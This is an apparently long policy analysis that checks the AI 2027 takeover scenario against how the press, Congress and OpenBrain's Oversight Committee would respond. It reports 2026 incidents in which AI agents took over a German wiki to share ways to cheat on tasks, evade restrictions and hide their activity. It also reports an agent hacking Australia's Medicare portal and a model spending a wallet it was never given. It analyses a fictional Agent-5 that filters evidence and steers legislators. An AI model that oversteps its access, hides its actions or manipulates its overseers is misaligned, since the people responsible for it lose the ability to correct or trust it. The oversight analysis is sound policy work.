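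OpenBrain doesn't need anyone to renew its permission to run Agent-4, so delay works in its favor. If Congress took as long as it did after the Snowden leaks, it would pass a law in October 2029, nearly two years after the last month in which AI 2027 gives humans a plausible chance of keeping control. The White House in the story moves much faster than Bush or Obama did, but its response looks more like the one to the wiretapping story than the one to Snowden, because the project continues under a formal overseer.

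### How the AI incidents of 2026 became public

In late August 2026 Sydney Von Arx of Nightingale and Cormac Slade Byrd, a trader turned AI researcher, searched the internet for signs of unauthorized behavior by AI agents. They found more than 15,000 edits by agents on DseWiki, a nearly abandoned German wiki for programmers. The agents had turned it into a message board, where they shared ways to cheat on tasks, get around OpenAI's restrictions and hide what they were doing. Seetharaman and Satter broke the story for Reuters on September 4 in *OpenAI agents hijacked German website in previously undisclosed AI breakout this spring*. Two people familiar with the matter told them that OpenAI officials had known for weeks and kept it quiet. Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote AI 2027, helped write the researchers' report.

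OpenAI admitted the next day that it had not disclosed the episode. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI to set misalignment disclosure rules after agents took over a wiki* (2026) reports that the company had treated misalignment largely as a research question, to be written up in technical publications. OpenAI had promptly announced July's breach of Hugging Face because it counted as a security incident. OpenBrain uses its definition of "deployment" in much the same way, since the company decides how to categorize an event and the category determines what outsiders are told.

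Twelve days after the Reuters story, OpenAI published six further cases and set up a new internal process for reporting safety problems, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). By mid-October its disclosure page listed 19 cases, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026). Most dated from May or June, but OpenAI had not discovered or disclosed them until months later.

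One of OpenAI's agents had also broken into a data portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance system. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from nearly 100 pages of emails and texts that a minister tabled in parliament at a senator's request. The agent was researching medical spending on June 19 when it hacked the portal and retrieved public and non-public data. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by August 12, after a review covering billions of training and evaluation runs. On September 10 it emailed an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where nobody noticed the message for almost 36 hours. The Prime Minister's office found out nine days after the email. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent had accessed patient records. *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare "unacceptable"* (Hollingworth,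 2026) reports that Anthony Albanese, the Prime Minister, described the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Sam Altman about the delay.

| Incident | When it happened | Who told the public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face breach | July 2026 | OpenAI | One day, by its own account, though the agents had gone undetected for more than a week |
| German wiki | From May 24 | Outside researchers and Reuters, on September 4 | About 15 weeks |
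| Medicare portal | June 19 | The Australian government, by September 24, after OpenAI's email | About 14 weeks |
| Four cases added to OpenAI's page in October | June | OpenAI | About four months |

Only the wiki case came to light against the company's wishes. But OpenAI's own reports contain evidence that no outsider could have found, because they draw on the models' written reasoning. In one report, a model found a cryptocurrency wallet that the testers had not given it and used it to make a payment. In its reasoning, the model first questioned whether it had permission, then concluded that the funds were "effectively abandoned". A reporter might have traced the payment but could not have seen this reasoning.

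Publicity changed OpenAI's conduct within two weeks, much faster than it changed surveillance law. But the change was voluntary, and it did OpenAI little harm beyond some embarrassment. According to *OpenAI's AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* (Nolan, 2026), no American law required OpenAI to disclose these cases. Democratic congressmen Pat Ryan and Greg Casar had asked the company after the Hugging Face breach whether it knew of similar cases, and Ryan said the company refused to answer.

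The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report serious incidents to regulators within 15 days, and the worst ones within two days. The European Commission confirmed that it had received a report on the wiki but wouldn't say when, so the public may learn nothing even when a developer reports promptly. Australia's government plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027.

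### What a reporter can verify from outside

The wiki researchers reached their main finding without a source inside OpenAI. They rebuilt the deleted pages from the site's edit history and found that about 98.5 percent of the edits came from addresses on Microsoft Azure, a cloud service that OpenAI sometimes uses. About half the accounts had names that suggested a link to OpenAI, such as "OpenAIResearcher". On June 21 visitors from OpenAI's network began to browse the wiki, and the next day the editing stopped. Insiders said that officials knew about the episode and had decided to say nothing, which the researchers could only infer from the logs.

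Other volunteers have had more trouble working out whose agents they've found. A group called Swarmchasers traced probable agent activity to at least 14 websites, including one for a high school chemistry class, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). Most of the new sites haven't been linked to any company.

Outsiders can do this kind of detective work only when agents reach the open internet. Forlini reported that OpenAI has since blocked its models from the live internet during training and evaluation, a sensible precaution that also removes the traces that let outsiders discover what the agents were doing. In AI 2027 there are probably no such traces. Agent-4 doesn't try to escape, because it gains more by staying trusted and designing its successor, and the White House has already ordered OpenBrain to restrict its internet connections.

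A reporter with no source could still learn a lot about OpenBrain in September 2027. Datacenters are hard to hide, former employees talk, and anyone can test Agent-3-mini. The reporter might well conclude that the company has a much stronger internal model, but none of this evidence would show whether that model is misaligned. Transformer complained in *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) that even for a model headed for release, outsiders had only OpenAI's word that it was safe.

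Outside investigators can learn more, but on the company's terms. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI brought in two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit. According to Nolan, OpenAI limited their review to roughly the week of the breach and allowed them only a few days in its offices. The review also left out a separate compromise of OpenAI's own systems that continued after that week. Peter Wildeford, an AI policy researcher, compared the review to investigating a plane crash after someone has destroyed the wreckage.

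Proving that the leaked misalignment memo is genuine would not prove that its central claim is true. The Times can presumably confirm that the memo is genuine by asking a second employee. But the claim is an inference about what Agent-4 is trying to do, and nobody can repeat the researchers' tests without a copy of Agent-4. The first document published from Snowden's collection, by contrast, was a court order, and anyone who accepted that it was genuine had to accept that the government was collecting phone records. The Times can report that OpenBrain's own experts fear the AI is working against them, but the executives can truthfully reply that the evidence is inconclusive.

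### Why there is no second story

A big leak usually leads to more reporting. Within hours of the Reuters article, Jonas Wiedermann-Möller, an independent researcher in Germany, had given the published data to his own AI agent and was finding more affected sites. The wiki report later added ten more. The race ending describes nothing like this after October 2027, although any of the ignored alignment researchers or the four outvoted committee members could call a reporter.

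AI 2027's treatment of the press is least convincing in October and November, when it mentions no follow-up stories. The purge in May and the wiretaps in August would discourage some sources, and only a few weeks pass between the vote and Agent-5's arrival. These facts explain why there would be fewer leaks, but they don't explain why there would be none. It is possible that follow-up stories do appear and AI 2027 omits them because they change nothing.

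From November, the better explanation is that Agent-5 makes sure the most alarming evidence never appears. The remaining critics can point only to patterns, such as Agent-5's habit of playing down arguments for actions that would harm its interests. To demonstrate this habit, a reporter would need records of many private conversations between Agent-5 and senior officials, who dread losing access to it. AI 2027 calls the critics "conspiracy theorists", and people who suspect that Agent-5's evidence is a trick get the same reputation.

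By December, the critics' record also counts against them. People remember warnings about AI-enabled bioweapons, mass disinformation and stock market crashes, and since none of these happened, they discount the new warnings too. This is poor reasoning, because the earlier warnings were largely about people misusing AI, which is a different danger from an AI with its own goals. The bioweapons warning may also have looked wrong because the precautions worked. In July the government thought that terrorists with Agent-3-mini's weights might be able to destroy civilization, but the weights stayed on OpenBrain's servers. An AI that waits until it is sure of winning will behave well for months, so its good behavior is weak evidence that the critics are mistaken.

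Real critics in 2027 would have better evidence than the critics in the scenario. Larsen told Axios that AI 2027 had "undersold how misaligned AIs would be this early". Anyone who warns about a deceptive model can now cite 19 cases that OpenAI itself published, which makes the warning harder to dismiss as a conspiracy theory. But the cases could also make warnings easier to dismiss if people get used to incidents that end without disaster. David Krueger, an AI researcher at the University of Montreal, told Nolan that people keep putting off deciding how to regulate AI, even though the next incident will involve a smarter system.

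Trust in the press probably matters more in December than it did in October. The first article confirmed the views of people who already disliked AI. A December article would have to persuade them that something is badly wrong while the economy is booming and they have impressive new apps on their phones. Gallup found in 2025 that 28 percent of Americans had a great deal or a fair amount of trust in newspapers, television and radio to report the news fully, accurately and fairly, the lowest figure it had recorded. The figure was 50 percent in 2005, the year of the wiretapping story, and 44 percent in 2013, the year of Snowden's. Only 8 percent of Republicans expressed that much trust in 2025, so a Republican White House would risk little with its own voters by dismissing whatever the Times printed.

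By December, people in the media can also choose from software that Agent-5 has designed. Newsrooms were using AI well before that. In a late 2024 survey of about 1,000 British journalists, published by the Reuters Institute for the Study of Journalism, 56 percent said they used AI for work at least once a week. Jenna Russell and colleagues ran an AI-text detector on 186,000 articles that American newspapers published in the summer of 2025, and estimated that AI had written about 9 percent of them, wholly or in part. The share was much lower in news reports at the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal, so the papers most likely to break a story like OpenBrain's seemed to rely on AI-written text the least.

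The main danger may come from using AI for transcription rather than writing. The British journalists used it most often for transcription, and recorded interviews can identify a source. If a reporter in December 2027 ran an interview with an OpenBrain employee through one of Agent-5's products, Agent-5 might learn who was talking before any editor did. AI 2027 doesn't describe this, but it says that copies of Agent-5 trained to keep government secrets have hidden ways of passing them on. A newspaper could protect its sources by keeping sensitive work away from such products. Its reporters would then be slower than their competitors, and officials who refuse to use Agent-5 already lose influence for the same reason.

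## Why do Congress's subpoenas lead nowhere?

After the leak, the technology industry and the intelligence agencies insist that the country is in an arms race it has to win. Kokotajlo and colleagues write that Congress "isn't buying it" and issues subpoenas in October. The race ending doesn't return to the matter until December, when the most powerful legislators are already confiding in Agent-5.

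For the subpoenas to lead nowhere, several things have to happen in those two months that AI 2027 does not describe. OpenBrain's executives and the administration's officials have to stall or satisfy their questioners behind closed doors. The alignment researchers, who have just lost an argument and presumably want more people to hear their case, have to keep quiet or make no impression. Party leaders have to accept the Oversight Committee as a substitute for a law. Nobody can succeed in attaching a condition about Agent-4 to a spending bill. Some members of Congress who were furious with OpenBrain in October have to start relying on its best product about eight weeks later.

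The stalling is plausible, but the researchers' silence is the hardest part to believe. The legislators' change of mood is understandable because they want to stop AI for different reasons. Some worry about lost jobs, others about misalignment or dangerous capabilities. Payments to displaced workers might satisfy a member who worries about jobs, and by the December holidays the economy is booming and politics has become friendlier and less partisan. The coalition against AI could fall apart even if none of its members decided that Agent-4 was safe.

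### What each power needs

Garvey (2021), a lawyer at the Congressional Research Service, told a House subcommittee that Congress has broad power to investigate, including how the government carries out existing laws. How quickly Congress can act depends on who else has to agree.

| Power | Who has to agree | Main weakness in October 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Public hearing | A committee chair and a willing witness | Witnesses can't lawfully discuss classified evidence |
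| Classified briefing | The executive branch, which can limit some briefings to eight members | Members can't tell voters, or often their own staff, what they heard |
| Criminal contempt | A majority of one chamber, then the Justice Department | The President supports OpenBrain |
| Civil suit | A chamber or its committee, then the courts | It takes months or years |
| Inherent contempt (arrest by the chamber itself) | A majority of one chamber | Neither chamber has used it since the 1930s |
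| Appropriations | Both chambers and the President, though either chamber can refuse to pass a bill | OpenBrain has plenty of private money |
| Statute | Both chambers, usually including 60 senators, and the President; or two-thirds of each chamber | The President can veto it |

A hearing is the quickest option. Frances Haugen, who leaked Facebook's internal research, testified to a Senate subcommittee on October 5, 2021, two days after she revealed her name on television. OpenBrain's researchers could also testify, and a subpoena would help them, because a confidentiality agreement doesn't generally excuse a witness from answering Congress. A televised hearing held before the Oversight Committee's close vote might do more than any law Congress could pass afterward.

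If the evidence is classified, the researchers would have to testify in a closed session. For the most sensitive covert operations, the President can limit notice to the party leaders in each chamber and the senior members of the two intelligence committees, eight people in all. Senator Jay Rockefeller was one of the few legislators who heard about the NSA's warrantless wiretapping before the New York Times exposed it. In July 2003 he wrote by hand to Vice President Dick Cheney that, as neither a technician nor a lawyer, he couldn't evaluate the program without consulting his staff or outside experts. He kept a copy of the letter, and the public heard nothing for another 29 months. A senator briefed on Agent-4's internal activity would find it at least as hard to evaluate.

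Members of Congress can, however, reveal secrets in official proceedings without being prosecuted, because the Constitution protects what they say there. Senator Mike Gravel used this protection in 1971 to read from the Pentagon Papers at a subcommittee meeting, though his colleagues could still have punished him. In the story, a member who had a copy of the probe results and was willing to take that risk could produce the second big revelation that the press never gets.

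Reluctant witnesses are more difficult. Hungar (2021), a former general counsel of the House, told the same subcommittee as Garvey that criminal contempt is unavailable against executive branch officials. The Congressional Research Service (2012) had explained that the Justice Department is unlikely to prosecute someone for withholding information that the President has decided to protect. Inherent contempt avoids the department because a chamber sends its own sergeant-at-arms to detain the witness. The Senate last used it in the 1930s against William MacCracken, an aviation lawyer who had let clients remove subpoenaed papers from his files.

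OpenBrain's executives are private citizens, so they are more exposed than officials to punishment for defying a subpoena. Prosecutors indicted Steve Bannon, a former adviser to President Trump, seven weeks after the House committee investigating the January 6 attack subpoenaed him in 2021. But Bannon never gave the committee any testimony, and the prosecutors who indicted him worked for President Biden. In AI 2027, prosecutors work for a President who wants OpenBrain to win. The House could still order the arrest of OpenBrain's chief executive if it were angry enough, but his lawyers would challenge the arrest in court within hours, and it's hard to imagine legislators trying this while he is offering to cooperate.

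### What the McGahn subpoena took

The best-known recent test of a congressional subpoena involved Donald McGahn, Trump's first White House counsel and a central witness in special counsel Robert Mueller's investigation of whether Trump had obstructed justice. The House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed McGahn on April 22, 2019, and scheduled his testimony for May 21. He didn't appear because Trump had ordered him not to, according to AP's *After 2-year battle, House panel to interview Trump counsel McGahn* (2021).

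The committee sued in August 2019 and won in November, when a district judge ruled that McGahn had to appear. An appeals panel dismissed the case in February 2020. The full appeals court reinstated it in August, but the panel dismissed it again later that month, ruling that no law gave the House a right to sue, as The Bulwark explained. By then the House had impeached Trump over a different matter and the Senate had acquitted him. A new Congress took office in January 2021, so the committee had to issue the subpoena again.

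The two sides settled in May 2021, after a new President took office, and McGahn answered questions on June 4, which was 774 days after the original subpoena. Roll Call's *House Democrats get little from Trump era subpoena fight* (2021) reported that the interview would be closed and limited to the public parts of Mueller's report, with a Justice Department lawyer present to tell McGahn when not to answer. Lawfare found that no such suit had ever given Congress the information it wanted from the executive branch in time to be useful and on grounds that clearly vindicated its powers.

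If a White House official received a subpoena in mid-October 2027 and resisted it for as long as McGahn did, the official would testify in late November 2029, about half a year before the AI kills almost everyone.

OpenBrain's executives would find it harder to delay than McGahn did, though, because they can't claim the immunity that Trump asserted for his aides. A closer match is Backpage, a classified advertising site that a Senate subcommittee investigated over sex trafficking. The subcommittee subpoenaed its chief executive in October 2015, the full Senate voted 96–0 to enforce the subpoena in March 2016, and a judge ordered him to comply that August. That took ten months, compared with two years for McGahn, but it is still eight months too long for the scenario.

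Congress usually obtains information from the executive branch through negotiation and political pressure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Resolving Subpoena Disputes Between the Branches*. OpenBrain would probably respond as most companies do, by promising full cooperation, handing over documents in batches and arguing about the rest. Congress could receive documents this way within weeks. But if OpenBrain's lawyers used Agent-4 or Agent-5 to search the files, which would be the obvious way to review millions of messages quickly, the AI under investigation would choose the evidence. AI 2027 doesn't include such an episode, but it would explain how the subpoenas could produce many documents without raising alarm.

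### When Congress has moved faster

History gives some reasons to doubt that Congress would be so helpless. On December 22, 1974, Seymour Hersh reported in the New York Times that the CIA had spied on Americans at home. Thirty-six days later the Senate voted 82–4 to set up an investigation under Senator Frank Church. His committee interviewed about 800 people and got secret files from agencies that had never faced a serious inquiry. In May 1975, with the investigation under way, the NSA shut down Shamrock, a program through which telegraph companies had been giving it copies of international telegrams for 30 years. No new law required it to. (The law came in October 1978, when Congress created the secret surveillance court.)

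Something similar happened to the Pentagon's Total Information Awareness program, which aimed to find terrorists by searching huge collections of personal data. The New York Times described the plan in November 2002. Congress restricted the program in February 2003 and cut off its funding that September, although Republicans controlled both chambers and the White House. Parts of the research continued in secret at other agencies.

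In both cases, real consequences followed a newspaper story about a secret technical program, which is evidence that a leak can move Congress. But both were slow by the scenario's standards. Shamrock ended almost five months after Hersh's article, and the same delay in the scenario would last until March 2028. Church also had unusual advantages. Nixon had resigned over Watergate a few months earlier, and few people thought that a pause in reading telegrams would let the Soviet Union take over the world.

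The third example is about AI itself. In May 2025 the House passed a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI laws, in a large budget bill. Its Senate supporters renamed it a "temporary pause", cut it to five years and tied it to federal broadband money, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI Preemption and "Generally Applicable" Laws*. On July 1 the Senate voted 99–1 to remove it. Ted Cruz, its main champion in the Senate, voted to remove it too. Much of the AI industry had wanted the moratorium and the President's party controlled the Senate, so the vote doesn't fit AI 2027's explanation that Congress can't stop OpenBrain because it is "too divided and/or deferential".

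But the Senate could preserve state laws on its own by removing one clause from a bill, and neither the House nor the President could force the clause back in. Stopping Agent-4 would require a new law, which the President would veto. Congress is "too slow" mainly when the President opposes it. When the President wants a law, Congress can pass it in days, as it did in September 2001, when it authorized military force three days after the terrorist attacks.

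Legislators who want to stop OpenBrain should therefore look for something they can refuse to do, most obviously passing the budget. Congress rarely finishes its spending bills before the federal fiscal year starts on October 1, so it passes a stopgap that often runs out in November or December. In the fall of 2025, a dispute over health insurance subsidies closed much of the government for 43 days. In 2027, a House majority could likewise block government funding and demand a ban on federal spending on Agent-4 or anything it designs.

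A congressional spending ban wouldn't stop OpenBrain from running Agent-4, because private investors paid for its datacenters. Canceling the defense contract might backfire, since the Oversight Committee exists only as an amendment to it. But a spending ban could keep Agent-5 out of the Cabinet departments and the military in December, and its work there is how it becomes a trusted adviser. AI 2027 doesn't explain why nobody tries this.

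### The Congress that will sit in 2027

AI 2027 skips the November 2026 midterms, although they decided who will be in Congress during the story's most important months. Democrats won both chambers, with 258 seats in the House according to *A Third Impeachment?* (Singh, 2026). In the story, the legislators most determined to stop AI belong to the opposition party, which will choose every committee chair in the real Congress that takes office on January 3, 2027.

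NPR's *Back in the majority, Democrats have plans for a long list* (2026) describes how Democrats intend to use their power. Robert Garcia, who is expected to lead the House Oversight Committee (unrelated to the Oversight Committee in AI 2027), summed up the plans as "LAWYER UP". The targets include the Epstein files, Elon Musk, the Iran war and the Trump family's businesses. An investigation of AI companies would have to compete with these for staff and attention.

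Even so, the change could matter well before October 2027. Two Democratic congressmen asked OpenAI about other incidents in 2026 and got no answer, which they couldn't compel as members of the minority. From January, their party's committee chairs can compel one. A committee that demanded the leading AI companies' internal safety memos in the spring of 2027 would have months to fight over them. OpenBrain's silo stays secret only because no outsider with legal power knows what to ask for, whereas a real committee would have plenty to ask about in the incidents OpenAI has already published.

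Passing laws will be harder. Gioino (2026) notes in *‘Lawyer up’* that Democrats can't override a veto. If every member votes, an override takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, 32 more than Democrats have there. In *What does it actually mean to flip Congress?*, Soisson (2026) describes the Senate margins as thin. Many in the new Congress want strict AI rules, but Londono (2026) points out in *The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity for a Sensible Approach* that the bills will have to get past an administration that prefers light regulation. He sees this as an opportunity for modest legislation.

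There is no shortage of bills. Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*, counted dozens in the two chambers by September, and McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, found legislators more willing to regulate than before but no quick path to a law. Several of the proposals share a bargain in which the industry gets relief from state laws in return for federal rules:

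- In June, Representatives Lori Trahan, a Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a Republican, published a draft that would override state AI laws for three years. A safety group objected that it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026).
- The FRONTIER Act, from July, would displace the main AI safety laws of California, New York and Illinois. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a critique of the bill, complains that it sets up a confidential channel for reporting incidents but drops the whistleblower protections of an earlier proposal.
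- In September, Senate negotiators were working on a draft that would give AI companies a duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, while also overriding state laws, as Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported.

The value of this bargain depends on what Congress gets. A federal power to block a model's release would do nothing about Agent-4, which OpenBrain never releases. If the same law also overrode California's SB 53, OpenBrain's researchers would lose their protection against retaliation, making the scenario slightly more likely.

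The Institute for Law & AI recommends overriding state laws only in narrow areas, after Congress has decided what the federal rule should be. It cites the Airline Deregulation Act of 1978, which stopped states from regulating airlines' rates, routes and services but left most other state aviation laws alone. This is sensible for a technology that changes over decades. In the institute's other example, electricity, states began to take over regulation in 1907 and Congress settled the federal role 28 years later, which is more time than anyone in AI 2027 has.

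The AI Futures Project has also had little confidence in Congress. In a 2026 essay, it called for an international agreement to delay superintelligence until 2040, and Axios listed a gridlocked Congress among the obstacles the group knew it faced.

### Who explains Agent-4 to a senator?

Even if a committee obtained the misalignment memo and all its supporting data by subpoena, its members would need someone to tell them whether random noise should improve a model's test scores. The Office of Technology Assessment used to advise Congress on questions like this. It employed about 140 people and cost about $22 million a year when Congress closed it in 1995 to save money. Some of its work has since moved to the Government Accountability Office, which set up a larger technology team in 2019, and fellowship programs place a few engineers and scientists in congressional offices. These people can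 write a good report on AI in several months, but they can't run tests on a secret model in two weeks.

The congressional committee's other sources would all have a stake in the answer. OpenBrain wants to keep going, the executive branch is its partner, and the experts at other AI companies work for its competitors. Members would probably hear two confident groups of scientists contradict each other, much as the Oversight Committee does before it votes to continue.

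Congressional staff preparing for a hearing might also ask an AI for help. In September 2025 Speaker Mike Johnson announced that the House would offer Microsoft's Copilot to thousands of staff, eighteen months after House administrators had banned it as a risk to data. Copilot ran largely on OpenAI's models, so staff who use it to prepare for a hearing on OpenAI are already relying on the company's own technology. That is fairly harmless while the assistant mostly drafts letters and summarizes bills, but it would be more harmful if the assistant had goals of its own and the hearing were about those goals.

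Agent-5 would appeal to House members, who can each employ only 18 permanent staff. Those staff answer mail, arrange visits and follow every issue before Congress, and they tend to leave for better-paid jobs. AI 2027 compares Agent-5 to the best employee anyone has ever had, working at 100 times human speed. Congressional ethics rules generally forbid gifts worth $50 or more, but they make an exception for things the government pays for, which could include Agent-5.

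Once the leaders of both parties confide in Agent-5, it can arrange deals that no human lobbyist could find. Legislators routinely trade votes, and to do so they need to know what others will accept. If 50 members tell Agent-5 what they want, it can look for bargains among 1,225 pairs of them. Without lying to anyone, it can find the trades that also suit OpenBrain and suggest those. To the members, this would seem like an unusually productive winter, and investigating Agent-5 would threaten the deals they had just made.

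### Two proposals for changing the default

Congress is bad at stopping a project that doesn't need its approval, so one remedy is to require approval. The Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments* proposes that Congress prohibit the executive branch from using AI in certain high-risk areas, then approve exceptions one system at a time. The name comes from the Senate's power to confirm senior officials, and the reasoning is similar: if a few AI systems will do the work of whole departments, choosing them matters as much as choosing the people who run those departments. Unlike a confirmation, which needs only a Senate vote, each approval would take an ordinary law, passed by both chambers and signed by the President.

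The President would submit a description of the system, its safeguards, its permitted users and its test results. Congress could add conditions or an expiry date. Officials who knowingly broke the ban, and companies that knowingly helped them, would face civil and criminal penalties. An administration that wanted to use Agent-5 in December 2027 would first have to win votes in both chambers, and the system would stay switched off while Congress delayed or was divided.

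The proposal has large gaps as a defense against Agent-5. It covers only the government's use of AI, so OpenBrain could go on running Agent-4. The restricted list might include areas such as criminal investigation, domestic intelligence and prosecution, but it probably wouldn't include military research or advising a Cabinet secretary on strategy. Testing and development would have advance approval, so Agent-5 could enter a department as a pilot project. Congress would also have to pass the original ban, which the President could veto.

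The institute considers a different objection the most compelling: Congress is unpopular and gridlocked, and may not be fit to judge the safety of AI systems. It answers that an executive branch run by AI without closer congressional oversight would almost certainly turn out badly, and that Congress should hire the experts it lacks. It proposes a Congressional AI Research Office with separate staff for the majority and the minority, people with security clearances, and secure computers on which members could try out a system. Such an office would be more useful than the story's October ban, because it could examine the researchers' evidence without relying on OpenBrain or the White House. It would have to exist by then, and its staff would have to work without Agent-5's help.

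The institute also lists mandatory reporting of serious incidents among the light-touch measures Congress might adopt. Representative Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) in June. Developers would have seven days to report dangerous capabilities, security breaches and safety incidents to the Commerce Department, which would have 48 hours to pass the most serious cases to Congress, according to Collab365's *US lawmaker proposes mandatory reporting for serious AI safety failures*. The draft it described had no penalties. The Great American AI Act, another bill that the Institute for Law & AI has analyzed, includes reporting requirements.

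Under Moran's deadlines, Congress could learn about Agent-4 in September, nine days after the researchers raised the alarm and while the company is still debating what to do. No one would have to risk prison to tell Congress. But the report would first go to the Commerce Department, where officials would decide whether the case was serious enough to send on. The department is part of an administration that already knows about the project and supports it. The law would work better if developers had to notify the two intelligence committees at the same time as the department.

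OpenBrain would also argue that nothing has happened yet, since Agent-4 hasn't escaped or hurt anyone. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025), which draws on nine reporting systems in other dangerous industries, treats whether to include near misses as a separate design choice, along with whether reports are mandatory and whether the people making them can stay anonymous. A law limited to actual harm would miss Agent-4, but one that covered every suspicious test result would send Congress so many reports that it might overlook the important one. A reasonable compromise would be to require a report whenever a company's own safety staff formally recommend that it stop using a model, because that rarely happens and is easy to recognize.

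### The election that the race ending leaves out

Americans will elect a President and a new Congress on November 7, 2028. In the slowdown ending, most voters in March want AI to stop, and the Vice President, who is running for President, is far behind. He campaigns on the administration's record of preventing dangerous superintelligence. The government then releases more information and signs a treaty with China, and by September he leads by five points. He wins easily. Even this election isn't entirely fair, because in May OpenBrain releases a public version of its AI with secret instructions to make people feel better about AI.

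The race ending describes robots, new weapons and an economic boom in 2028, but doesn't mention that year's election. Kokotajlo and colleagues may have thought the election would make no difference, and on their timeline it wouldn't, because the winners take office in January 2029, more than a year too late. Whoever wins will probably have used Agent-5 or its products in the campaign. New officials also know less than the people they replace, so they'd need its advice even more.

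The campaign could matter much earlier. Presidential candidates debate in the autumn before an election year, so in October 2027 a dozen politicians would be looking for an issue and would find one in the leak. Some would surely promise to shut Agent-4 down. They'd have a strong reason to keep the subpoenas in the news, and members of Congress facing spring primaries would have a reason to be seen enforcing them. A Vice President who wanted the nomination might not want to defend a 6–4 vote to keep using an AI that its own makers had called untrustworthy.

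None of this would produce a law by December, but it would make it much harder for everyone in Washington to lose interest at once. Agent-5 would have to win over the opposition's candidates as well as the President's allies, during the weeks when attacking OpenBrain was the easiest way to get television coverage.

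## Why does the Oversight Committee let Agent-4 and Agent-5 continue?

The White House takes charge of OpenBrain in October 2027 by amending a contract, whereas Congress would need to pass a law. The amendment creates the Oversight Committee, the only body in AI 2027 that votes on whether to keep using Agent-4. That month its members hear the case against Agent-4, and most of them reject it. In November they enthusiastically back Agent-5, which by then controls what evidence reaches them.

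### What the committee is

AI 2027 describes a "joint management committee" of OpenBrain's leaders and several government employees. The scenario doesn't say who chairs it, what happens in a tie, or whether it publishes its decisions. It also mentions no law establishing the committee, no members from outside the company and the government, and no staff of the committee's own.

The Oversight Committee's role is closer to management than oversight, because the same people decide how fast OpenBrain goes and judge whether it is going too fast. Congress split up the Atomic Energy Commission in 1974 because it had a similar conflict, both promoting nuclear power and regulating it. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission took over the regulation. Its commissioners are confirmed by the Senate, can't hold a financial stake in the industry, and have a few thousand employees who can check a company's calculations.

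The committee makes more sense as a response to the White House's other worries, such as the power of a private company whose aims might diverge from the country's. Seats on the committee give officials a say over the company, but this helps with misalignment only if the officials know something OpenBrain's leaders don't, or weigh the danger differently. In the story, the officials are at least as worried about China as the executives are.

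### What the announcement does

The White House tells the public about the new oversight before the committee has decided anything about Agent-4. It can then ask legislators who want a shutdown to let the committee do its work, which gives those who would rather avoid a fight a respectable reason to agree.

The announcement probably calms Washington more than it calms voters. In the slowdown ending, the President and OpenBrain's chief executive say they are taking safety very seriously, and the public doesn't believe them. In the race ending, OpenBrain officially says it is adding safety measures, and AI 2027 gives no sign that the public learns the result of the vote. The newspapers never get a second story, but they would have had one if people had known that four of the ten overseers wanted to stop using Agent-4.

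Something similar may have happened on September 29, 2026, when President Trump and six AI companies signed an accord on "super intelligence" after a summer of incidents involving AI agents. The accord is voluntary and covers internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The White House was considering whether to make it binding, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*. The accord will have been a step toward regulation if that happens, but otherwise it will mainly have given officials a response to cite.

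In August the White House also said it wouldn't publish its framework for vetting advanced models before release, Forlini (2026) reported in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework*. Outsiders therefore can't tell how demanding a standard a model has met when it passes. The public in AI 2027 can't judge the Oversight Committee's approvals either, because nobody has announced what would make it refuse one.

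### Why the chief executive is still in charge

The White House keeps OpenBrain's chief executive after employees protest, and he later proposes the plan that lets Agent-4 continue.

The episode resembles what happened at OpenAI in November 2023. On Friday the 17th, four of the six members of its nonprofit board fired Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. They had full legal authority to do it. By Monday, more than 700 of about 770 employees had signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, which had offered them jobs. Ilya Sutskever, who had voted to fire Altman, signed it too. Late on Tuesday, the company announced that Altman would return. Two of the directors who had opposed him, Helen Toner and Tasha McCauley, left the board.

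The directors had explained very little, which made it hard to take their side. The employees also had money at stake, since they were about to sell shares at a valuation of roughly $86 billion. The crisis shows that a board can be unable to use its power to dismiss a chief executive. It doesn't show how staff would react to a dispute over a dangerous model, because a law firm's later review concluded that the dismissal followed a breakdown of trust and was not about the safety of OpenAI's products.

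Toner said in 2024 that the board had learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman had several times given it inaccurate information about the company's safety processes. A board that gets most of its information from the chief executive will struggle to judge him, and even more to explain its judgment to others.

The employee protests are a less convincing reason to back down in AI 2027 than they were at OpenAI, which couldn't build its models without Altman's employees. By June 2027 most people at OpenBrain can no longer contribute usefully to the research, so the White House could let the protesters walk out and Agent-4 would continue the work. The White House might still fear more leaks, spies recruiting angry former employees, or how it would look for a government to seize a company. Any of these would explain its retreat better than the loss of the protesters' labor.

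### October: people persuade people

The researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the entire project depends on an AI that may be working against it. If OpenBrain keeps trusting Agent-4, they say, there is a serious chance of an AI takeover. Their opponents call the evidence inconclusive. They also argue that the United States could slow down and keep its lead only by sabotaging the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or by negotiating a last-minute treaty, and both options seem extreme.

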